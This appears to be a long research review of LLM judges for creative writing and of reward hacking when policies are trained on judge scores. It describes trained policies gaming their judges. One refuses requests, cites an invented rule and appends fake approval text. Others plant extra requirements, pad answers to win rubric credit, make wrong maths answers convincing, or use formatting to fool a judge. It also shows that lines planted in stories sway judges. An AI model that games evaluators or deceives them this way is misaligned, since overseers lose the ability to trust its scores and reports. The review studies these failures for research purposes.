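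In advertising, LLM judges agreed only weakly with humans about which models did best. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) asked 678 people who work in advertising and marketing to compare short campaign ideas and insights from 16 models for 100 brands, and collected 11,012 comparisons. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs, with three different prompts and three kinds of brief. The 27 Spearman correlations between the judges' rankings of the models and the human rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 of them were no higher than 0.35. With only 16 models to rank, a correlation below about 0.50 could easily be chance, and only five were above that.

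Bhat and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should not use LLM judges to rank models for this work, but the human ranking was weak too. The professionals would prefer the top model to the bottom one only about 61% of the time. Each model appeared in about 460 comparisons per kind of brief, so its win rate has an error of roughly two percentage points, and the win rates were mostly between 45% and 55%. A second panel of professionals might also have produced a different ranking.

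Agreement was better on practical ideas. For *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people for workplace problems and for saving water. Three trained raters and six small or older models scored them. Each model's correlation with the raters' average was between 0.41 and 0.52. Combining the models gave a correlation of 0.50, no better than the best single model.

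Lyu and colleagues also asked the models how important 26 criteria are to creativity. People had treated all 26 as important in earlier research, but the models as a group endorsed only 17. Like people, the models emphasized novelty, but they mostly dismissed a product's social and market context, such as its brand or how fashionable it is. In an experiment with 15 Kickstarter products, adding this kind of information changed people's creativity ratings significantly but barely affected the models'. The models may be right to give this information little weight, since a famous brand doesn't make an idea more original, but a developer who wants to predict people's opinions would have to count the difference as an error.

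### Why judges prefer prose by language models

Tutone and colleagues describe their judge's preference for LLM stories as self-preference, but the judge, Llama 3.3, didn't write any of them. The LLM judges in the cue-word study also preferred LLM stories, which came from 60 different models. A judge that favoured only its own writing could not produce these results.

A broader version of the explanation, that a judge favours any text resembling its own, is still possible. There is good evidence that recognition can affect scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges changed their scores for identical text when the researchers changed the label naming its author. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a judge recognising an answer as its own and preferring it, among cases where the preference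 was harmful. The correlation is weaker evidence than the label result, since a judge may claim an answer as its own because it considers the answer good. Neither result shows that a judge treats another company's model as itself.

LLM judges may instead favor predictable text. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word, and text from language models tends to have low perplexity. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all eleven qualities, even originality and novelty, where unpredictable writing might be expected to do well. The pattern also appeared among the human stories alone, so it doesn't only reflect the difference between human and LLM writing. Human readers also weakly preferred predictable text.

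Predictability could account for most of judges' bias toward their own answers on health questions, but much less of it on coding problems. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares how judges treat their own and other models' answers when all of the answers have low perplexity, meaning they are predictable. The ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.03 for health questions and 1.48 for coding problems. The study didn't test fiction.

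A simpler possibility is that the judge detected mistakes that the readers didn't see. Its fluency scores averaged 4.43 for the Reddit stories and 5.00 for the LLM stories, while the readers' scores differed by only 0.19. Amateur stories often contain errors and awkward sentences, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read them in Italian saw a language model's sentences instead of the author's. If many of the Italian readers used the translation, it may have hidden some of the differences that the judge was scoring.

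Length alone is an unlikely cause in that study. The researchers limited the LLM stories to 500 words, while LitBench's stories from the same forum average 550. If their human stories were similar in length, a judge that simply favored longer texts would have favored the human stories. A preference for detail fits the results better, because the judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and had no relation to its surprise scores. The readers' creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality, surprise and value.

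The readers also rated the LLM stories as more detailed, by 0.37 points, so the judge was right about that, but it mistakenly treated detail as creativity. Detail is also easy to measure without a judge. In the Persian study, the number of different words in a text, excluding common ones such as "the", correlated at 0.67 with readers' ratings of elaboration. On the human texts, this count matched those ratings significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

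## Does an LLM judge give the same work the same score twice?

LLM judges often change their scores for the same work. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a judge that gives a story a 7 may give it an 8 when a developer repeats the same request. The score may also change if the developer rewords the prompt, shows two stories in the opposite order, or switches judges. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation, but it can't remove the effects of the prompt or the judge, which are present in every run.

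### Repeating the same request

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They did three tasks:

- deciding whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article;
- scoring summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance;
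- reading two chatbots' conversations with a user and choosing the better one, or calling a tie.

The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters when most works get the same verdict. Two judges that each approve 95% of summaries at random will agree on 90.5% of them, but their alpha will be about 0. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

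| Judge | Checking summaries | Choosing a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of the judges reached 0.8 on either task. Choosing a conversation is more like judging creative work than the other task is, because most of the questions have no single correct answer and the prompt asked judges to consider creativity, among other qualities. Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

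Consistency also depended on which quality the judges scored. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model repeated their scores for coherence and factual consistency fairly well, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency. The way alpha is calculated may partly explain the fluency result. If nearly all the summaries are fluent, the disagreement expected by chance is low, so a few one-point changes are enough to lower alpha.

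None of the three tasks focused on creative writing, and the judges are small by 2026 standards. The newer models did better, so a current frontier model would probably be more consistent. Different human raters didn't agree very closely on the conversations either, with an alpha of 0.48. Nobody asked them to judge the same pair twice, so this figure isn't equivalent to a judge's agreement with itself.

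### One chance 8 in a group of eight

GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which can turn a little noise into a strong training signal. Suppose that a policy writes eight equally good stories, and that the judge gives seven of them a 7 and one of them, by chance, an 8. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, which gives these advantages:

story with the 8: (8 − 7.125) / 0.331 = +2.65

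each story with a 7: (7 − 7.125) / 0.331 = −0.38

An advantage of 2.65 is the highest any output in a group of eight can get. If the eighth story had really been much better than the others and scored 10, its advantage would have been the same. One point of noise therefore has the same effect on the policy as a real difference of three points.

Even a fairly consistent judge would often cause this. If it gives an 8 to one in ten of these equally good stories and a 7 to the rest, 57% of groups will contain at least one 8. Each of those groups will change the policy, although the differences in score don't reflect differences in quality.

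Many of these changes will cancel out. If the 8 goes to a story at random, the noise will slow the policy's progress but won't push it in any particular direction over thousands of groups. If the chance of an 8 depends on something in the text, the changes will add up. For example, a judge that gives an 8 to 10% of short stories and 20% of equally good long ones will teach the policy to write longer stories.

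Chance can also take training in very different directions when early accidents affect later rewards. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters, rewarding it with the score from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers. Zhong repeated the training 60 times, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the score. All of the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but some of the resulting models claimed to have human-like feelings, while one wrote hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it probably exaggerates the problem for developers who use a separate judge, because the model's standards for judging itself could change along with its answers.

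### How many calls does a small difference need?

Suppose that a developer revises a story and its score rises from 7 to 8. Whether this shows an improvement depends on how much the judge's scores vary when the story stays the same. Assume that repeated scores for one story have a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between two single scores then has this standard error:

standard error = 0.6 × √2 = 0.85

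The one-point rise is 1.2 standard errors. If the errors are roughly normal, the scores of two equally good versions would differ by at least a point about 24% of the time, so the rise is weak evidence that the revision helped.

Smaller differences need many more calls. If the judge scores each version k times and the developer averages the results, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(2/k). Researchers commonly require a difference of 1.96 standard errors, which two equal works would exceed only 5% of the time. For a gap of 0.3 points to reach that threshold, the developer needs:

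k = 2 × (1.96 × 0.6 / 0.3)² ≈ 31

That is 31 calls for each version, or 62 in total. Even then, a true gap of 0.3 would reach the threshold only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.3 as above it. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 63 calls per version.

A developer comparing two systems learns more from scoring 31 different stories once each than from scoring one story 31 times. Both average out the judge's noise equally well, but using different stories also shows whether the difference between the systems holds for more than one story.

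### Changing the order or the wording

No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 48 stories by ten-year-olds. The model made 398 comparisons that teachers had already made with high reliability. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero, so repeating a request should have given nearly the same answer. But reversing the order of the stories in each pair changed 23% of the model's decisions, and it tended to prefer the story that came second.

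If all of the changed decisions went to the second story, the model chose the second story 61.5% of the time across both orders. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, reports a similar rate for eight models, which chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Human judges in No More Marking's database picked the story on the left in 51% of about 37 million decisions. This means people have almost no consistent preference for one side, but it doesn't show that they would make the same decision twice.

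Telling a judge to ignore the order of the options doesn't reliably reduce position bias. Padolsey found that an instruction to avoid this bias increased the preference for the second option by more than five percentage points with one style of label and had different effects with others. Replacing letter labels with neutral ones such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by four to seven points but did not remove it.

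Pointwise scores have similar problems. In Padolsey's tests, scores for clarity were about 3.5% lower when clarity was the last criterion in the rubric. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, but 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time. Changing the scale made a larger difference. One text's average score for sexism was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

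Padolsey also had a model compare haiku in pairs and turned the results into a ranking with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The ranking changed substantially when only the wording of the comparison prompt changed. Some of that change could be ordinary variation between runs, which a second ranking with the same prompt would have revealed. But a developer who publishes a ranking from one prompt can't tell whether another reasonable prompt would have produced a different winner.

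Long rubrics may make judges more lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges apply a rule the same way alone as within a larger set. In one case, a chatbot told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked the response against that rule alone, but found no violation when it used OpenAI's full set of rules for its models, which contains the same rule.

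The inconsistency was almost always in this direction, and it grew with the size of the ruleset for every model tested. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but training the judge further and making the rules clearer did. The study concerned rules for chatbots, and a rubric for stories usually has far fewer items. Still, a developer who adds ten criteria to a rubric should check whether the scores on the original criteria have changed. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem but costs more.

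Judges can also be swayed by claims about a story's quality, whether these appear in the prompt or in the story itself. When No More Marking added two invented experts to the prompt who always preferred the weaker story, Claude changed 75% of its original decisions, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%. This could be reasonable, since expert opinions are normally evidence, but the organisation got a similar result by putting the experts in the stories themselves. In one pair, Claude consistently preferred the second story until a line was added to the end of each, calling the first technically expert and the second technically weak. It then consistently chose the first. It cited spelling, grammar and organisation and didn't mention the added lines, which shows that a judge can give a convincing explanation that leaves out the real reason for its verdict.

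### Changing the judge

Developers regularly replace a judge with a newer or cheaper model, and the new one may use the scale differently. One possible reason is the model's character, meaning the dispositions and values that AI companies now deliberately train their models to have. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different characters score the same stories and found that the judge's character shifted the scores.

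The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This fits the evidence from human and LLM stories, where judges preferred machine-written work even when another company's model had written it. Sharing a model family with the author also didn't help a judge recognise the author's character.

The effect of such a shift depends on how the developer uses the scores. If one judge gives every story half a point more than another, the two produce identical advantages in GRPO, because the formula subtracts the group mean. A shift that is larger for some stories than for others changes which ones the policy learns from. In a report, even a uniform shift can be mistaken for a change in quality. If the average score rises from 6.8 to 7.3 in the same month that the developer changes judges, the stories may not have improved. The developer can check by having the new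 judge score the old stories.

Different judges sometimes agree closely, as Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 did in the cue-word study. But much of that agreement could come from the large gap between the scores they gave people's stories and models' stories. Judges can agree on which set is better but disagree on which story is best within each set, and training requires them to choose within a set.

### Averaging, pairwise comparison and panels

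Averaging is the simplest remedy, and it reduces random error. Haldar and Hockenmaier combined the three runs of each judge by majority vote and compared the results with human labels for the summaries. This cost three times as much as a single run and raised accuracy modestly, from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3.

Setting the temperature to zero is cheaper, but it mostly hides the variation. If a judge would give a story a 7 in 55% of runs and an 8 in 45%, it will give a 7 every time at temperature zero, and the developer will never learn that an 8 was almost as likely. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this setting also reduced accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses were between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the normal variation between runs.

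Liu and colleagues' method of weighting each possible score by its probability keeps this information and needs only one call. The same judge would give the story a 7.45. But if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities reflect only its uncertainty after that particular reasoning. Another run might produce different reasoning and different probabilities.

In training, the number of calls needed depends on how different the stories in a group really are. Suppose that their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that the judge's noise again has a standard deviation of 0.6. The reliability of a single score is:

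reliability = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2

Four fifths of the variance that the policy learns from is then noise. Averaging four calls per story raises the reliability to 0.5, and averaging 16 raises it to 0.8. Scoring each story in a group of eight 16 times takes 128 calls per prompt.

Pairwise comparison could also reduce noise, because the judge no longer has to decide what a 7 means. No More Marking uses it with teachers because extensive research has found it more reliable than marking against a scheme. It is unclear whether this carries over to LLM judges. In *Rating Roulette*, the judges were less consistent at choosing between conversations than at checking summaries, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to show that pairwise judging was the cause. For rankings, Padolsey recommends scoring each item separately against clear criteria, because pairwise results depend so much on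 labels and order.

A developer can cancel a preference for one position by asking for each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. At the rate No More Marking found, 23% of comparisons would end as ties. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 56 judgements instead of 28. The procedure doesn't correct a preference for long stories, because a judge with that preference favours the longer story in either position.

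Panels of different judges can average out some of the quirks of individual models. How much they help depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If every judge's errors have the same variance and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, a panel of m judges has this error variance:

panel error = single-judge error × (r + (1 − r) / m)

If judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging three judges cuts the error variance to a third. If r = 0.5, it cuts the variance only to two thirds, and no panel, however large, can get it below half. Padolsey found that models from the same family tend to have similar biases, and warns that a panel may reinforce a bias its members share. Combining models brought no consistent improvement in the studies of practical ideas and Persian texts.

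### Consistent scores can still be wrong

LLM judges can be far more consistent than people and still disagree with them. In one experiment, ten English teachers wrote 200 stories between them and GPT-4 wrote another 200, all up to 400 words long and from the same Reddit prompts. Eight experts in English literature then rated all 400 stories from 1 to 3 on six aspects of creativity, without knowing who wrote them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also rated the stories, each at eight temperatures and in eight roles, such as novelist, editor and journalist.

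GPT-3.5 gave the same fluency score in all eight roles for 96% of the stories. The rubric defined fluency as the number of ideas a writer explores. The eight people rarely all gave the same score, and they never did for the originality of a human-written story.

The comparison favours the models, because it sets one model in eight roles against eight different people. A fairer test would have one person rate the same stories eight times. Some of the models' agreement is also of little use to a developer. GPT-4o gave every GPT-4 story a 3 for elaboration in every role, so its scores were perfectly consistent, but a developer couldn't use them to find the most detailed story. Tutone and colleagues' judge had the same fault, because it gave nearly every story a 5.

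Some of GPT-4's stories stopped mid-sentence, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o still gave them full marks for elaboration. This is partly a problem with the rubric, since an unfinished story can be rich in detail, and a separate check for completeness would catch it. A clearer example of a consistent error is the scoring of a human-written story in which Leonardo DiCaprio tries to ruin his career with bad films and wins an Oscar by accident. GPT-3.5 gave it 3 for originality at every setting, and GPT-4o gave it 2 at every setting. The human raters' average was 1.38. Averaging either model's scores across all its settings would not have brought them any closer to the human average.

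## What happens when a system is trained to please the judge?

A policy trained on an LLM judge's scores can learn to raise those scores without improving its work. In the clearest experiment so far, a small model got nearly perfect scores from its judge by refusing users' requests and then praising its own refusals. It also beat much larger models on a creative-writing benchmark. Most of the other evidence comes from medicine, science and mathematics, where researchers can check more of what the judge approves. There are only a few informal tests for jokes and fiction.

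### A judge trained to imitate another judge

Liu and colleagues, who work at Meta and Yale, adapted the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large model stands in for human opinion. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The experiment had four steps:

1. The reference judge scored responses to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
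2. The researchers trained smaller judges to predict these scores. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters.
3. They used GRPO to train three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the smaller judges' scores, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. At intervals during training, the reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Some of the smaller judges were non-reasoning judges, which output only a score. The others were reasoning judges, which write out their thoughts first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a round of GRPO with this reward:

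reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that misses by one point loses about 0.01, and a judge that misses by nine points loses the whole reward.

The non-reasoning judges produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

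With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at the graph would have concluded that training had worked, because the scores came from a strong judge that took no part in training the policy.

The Llama policy had learned to refuse requests, claim that an invented rule prohibited them, and add text that looked like an independent assessment approving the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy declined to write one. The reference judge accepted the invented rule, found nothing adversarial in the response and gave it a 9.

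### A high score for creative writing

The same policy also got undeservedly high scores from a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests, in which GPT-4.1 judges each model's response against one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Among the models that Liu and colleagues hadn't trained, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%.

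Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise judge, scored 90.8%, or 99.2% without the benchmark's adjustment for style. It wrote extra requirements into its outputs and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the competing response at a disadvantage.

These results show that a model can get a high score for creative writing from an LLM judge without writing better stories. The training requests covered many kinds of task, so a policy trained only on stories might not learn the same trick. The trick also worked less well for the policies that started from the two Qwen models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer judge might recognise the pattern. The developer of a story-writing system could have found this problem by reading a few outputs, since a refusal is obviously not a story. It would be much harder to catch a policy that wrote passable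 stories with the features its judge overrates.

### Why a good test score didn't predict the result

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of examples. Liu and colleagues did this with 738 examples and measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha. The table compares these scores with the results of training policies using each judge.

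| Judge | Agreement with reference | Reference judge's scores late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.88 | Fall |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning copied from reference | 0.89 | Rise |
| 4B, reasoning copied from reference | 0.86 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.86 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.85 | Fall |

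Reference scores fell for the policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by only 0.01 on the test, but reference scores rose for one judge's policies and fell for the other's. Agreement also does not show whether a rise in reference score is genuine, and here the rise came from deceptive outputs.

One reason is that the test contains only responses that existing models had written. Suppose a judge badly overrates one kind of text that makes up one in 10,000 of a policy's outputs before training. A test with 738 examples has only a 7% chance of including any of it. But a policy that trains for 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 outputs per step, produces more than 1.2 million outputs. Even at the original rate, about 120 of them would be this kind of text, and training on the judge's scores would raise that rate.

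Another reason is that the test measures similarity to the reference judge, including its mistakes. A judge that has copied the reference judge's reasoning may have the same weaknesses, so both are likely to overrate the same responses. This would explain why the judges that developed their own reasoning gave such different results. The policies trained with them found responses that those judges overrated but the reference judge did not. Liu and colleagues interpret the result more favourably, as evidence that a judge learns more from detailed reasoning than from scores alone. Both explanations could be true, and the study has no human ratings to distinguish them.

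Longer reasoning did help by the reference judge's standard. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens (words or parts of words) before scoring. Policies trained with the briefest judge showed the worst reward hacking. However, policies trained with the judge that reasoned longest were among those that learned to deceive the reference judge.

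### Warnings, rubrics and penalties

In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues had seen policies try to manipulate judges, so they had already added protections to the judge's prompt. The prompt marked where the response began and ended, and told the judge to treat any response designed to get a high score as very poor. After discovering the refusals, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the specific trick, and put warnings in the system prompt, which models normally give priority. The reference judge still didn't detect the trick after these changes.

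Rubrics improved the judges' test scores but not the training results. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the researchers gave these rubrics to a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters. Before that judge was trained on the reference scores, the rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 0.42 to 0.61. After training, they raised it only from 0.88 to 0.90. Policies trained with this judge still showed the usual reward hacking.

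A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the problem either. The researchers tried four penalty strengths with a non-reasoning judge, and the reference judge's scores fell with all of them. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result, although neither study rules out that a different kind of penalty could work.

These failures concern a judge that gives one overall score, even when it has a rubric to consult. Many developers instead have the judge check each criterion separately, so an output that praises itself would need to persuade the judge on every item. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways policies exploit such rewards.

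### A mistaken judge or an incomplete rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric in two ways. It can get credit for criteria it hasn't met because the judge makes a mistake, or it can meet the criteria and still get worse because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, calls the first verifier failure and the second rubric-design limitations. The paper covers questions in medicine and science, not creative work.

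Each question had its own rubric with weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that a judge marked as met. The researchers trained the main policy, Qwen2.5-7B, separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results but took no part in training.

To measure judges' mistakes, the researchers looked at criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier:

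exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's new credits were for things it hadn't done, according to the panel. The strong judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it, as the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

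Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many:

- In 36% of cases, the judge approved a response that met only part of a criterion.
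- In 35%, it gave credit for something that the response only implied or left out.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the specific one.

A judge could make the same mistakes with story rubrics. If a criterion asks for a betrayal that grows out of an earlier kindness, a judge might approve any story that contains a betrayal. This is an inference, because nobody in the study scored fiction.

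The researchers then looked for faults in the rubrics themselves. They had the panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained with the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy for 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model for 78.4% of questions when it didn't.

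On a seven-point scale, training improved the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Conciseness fell most because the policy learned to write much longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second kind. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. They didn't test whether a policy would behave differently if the rubrics had more criteria about what to avoid.

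I expect rubrics for fiction to have a similar imbalance, because it is easier to ask for a twist, a strong image and a distinctive voice than to list every way a story can be tedious.

A policy could then earn a higher score for a worse story by filling it with twists and images. The Llama judge that Tutone and colleagues tested already tended to treat detail as creativity, which would make the problem worse.

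*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some criteria from the reward at every training step so that a policy can't rely on one template. This could make a fixed list of criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a penalty missing from the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest a way to decide when to stop training without using a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each question, and calculate how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, it can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it was still rising at the end of training, when the panel preferred the original model's answers.

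The whole study relies on language models as the standard, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that agreement doesn't validate its overall preferences.

### Wrong answers that convince several judges

In mathematics, researchers can check how far a judge's approval has moved from the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts. Each model answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou checked the final answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training.

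After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. This gave it more wrong answers to make convincing. If a is the share of answers that are correct, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is:

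gap = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can't be larger than 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment this limit was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was 0.09. A judge is therefore most dangerous as a reward when the policy is bad at the task. If a policy rarely writes original stories, it may have similar room to fool a judge of originality, but this is only an analogy, since originality has no equivalent of a correct answer.

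Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families check the wrong answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 44% before training to 55% after it, although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts. Training on the three judges' combined verdict didn't help either. The weakness of panels is that judges share errors, and it is most serious here because a policy can learn to produce exactly the answers that all the judges wrongly accept.

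Having the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. This method suits problems with a single correct answer, because the judge can reject any answer that differs from its own. It doesn't work the same way for stories, because a good story can differ from the one the judge wrote.

Arena-Hard partly tests the idea without exact matching. For its harder general questions, the judge is told to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. Liu and colleagues' pairwise-trained policy still scored 86.2% there.

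Reward hacking can also appear suddenly in one model and not in others. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B policy that GPT-4o judged on factual questions. At around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the responses the judge marked correct contained the correct answer. The policy had learned a style with headings, bullet points and bold text that the judge rewarded. Three other models and every other combination of rewards looked normal, so a developer can't assume that a judge is safe because one policy trained on it without trouble.

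### Jokes and literary nonsense

The most direct account of training for creativity is an informal one, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Generating the Funniest Joke with RL (According to GPT-4.1)* describes using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first reward was a score from 1 to 5 for how funny a joke was. Under this reward, the policy learned to repeat well-known jokes, which can be funny but don't show creativity.

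The author then added originality to the rubric. The reward rose steadily, but the jokes became absurd, and the policy often added "bonus jokes" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality to a joke with a tiny alien spaceship, and the author disagreed. In a third prompt, the author asked the judge only for a humour score but told it to consider originality. The reward rose again, and the policy started writing jokes about people being cheated by the devil. The author restarted training from an earlier version of the policy, but the eventual winner was still absurd.

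These runs show how the choice of reward changed the policy's jokes, but they don't measure how funny the jokes were. The only evidence that they weren't funny is the opinion of the author and a few commenters. Nobody collected ratings from readers who didn't know how the jokes had been made. One commenter got a much lower score by changing the judge's prompt. Claude first gave a joke 6 out of 10, but when told that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, it gave the joke 3 and criticised it accurately. Another commenter tried the same approach and still got a 7.

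Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 would give nonsense high scores for literary quality. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes his tests. He started with a plain passage about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made many versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate them out of 10.

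The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One of Heilig's most extreme versions, which they rated highly, included the phrase "Photons whispering prayers". Tutone and colleagues' judge, by contrast, gave less predictable stories lower scores, but those were ordinary stories, while Heilig's most extreme phrases hardly made sense. A judge's behaviour on ordinary stories may not predict how it scores this kind of text, which a policy can discover in training.

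Heilig had the models score text but didn't train a policy on the scores, and his study hasn't been peer reviewed yet. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, questioned whether people are so different, and the report mentions no human ratings of the same phrases. Heilig also said that after he published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. Even if it had, recognising particular phrases wouldn't protect a judge in training, because the policy would keep producing new ones.

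## Can a judge be made good enough to train on?

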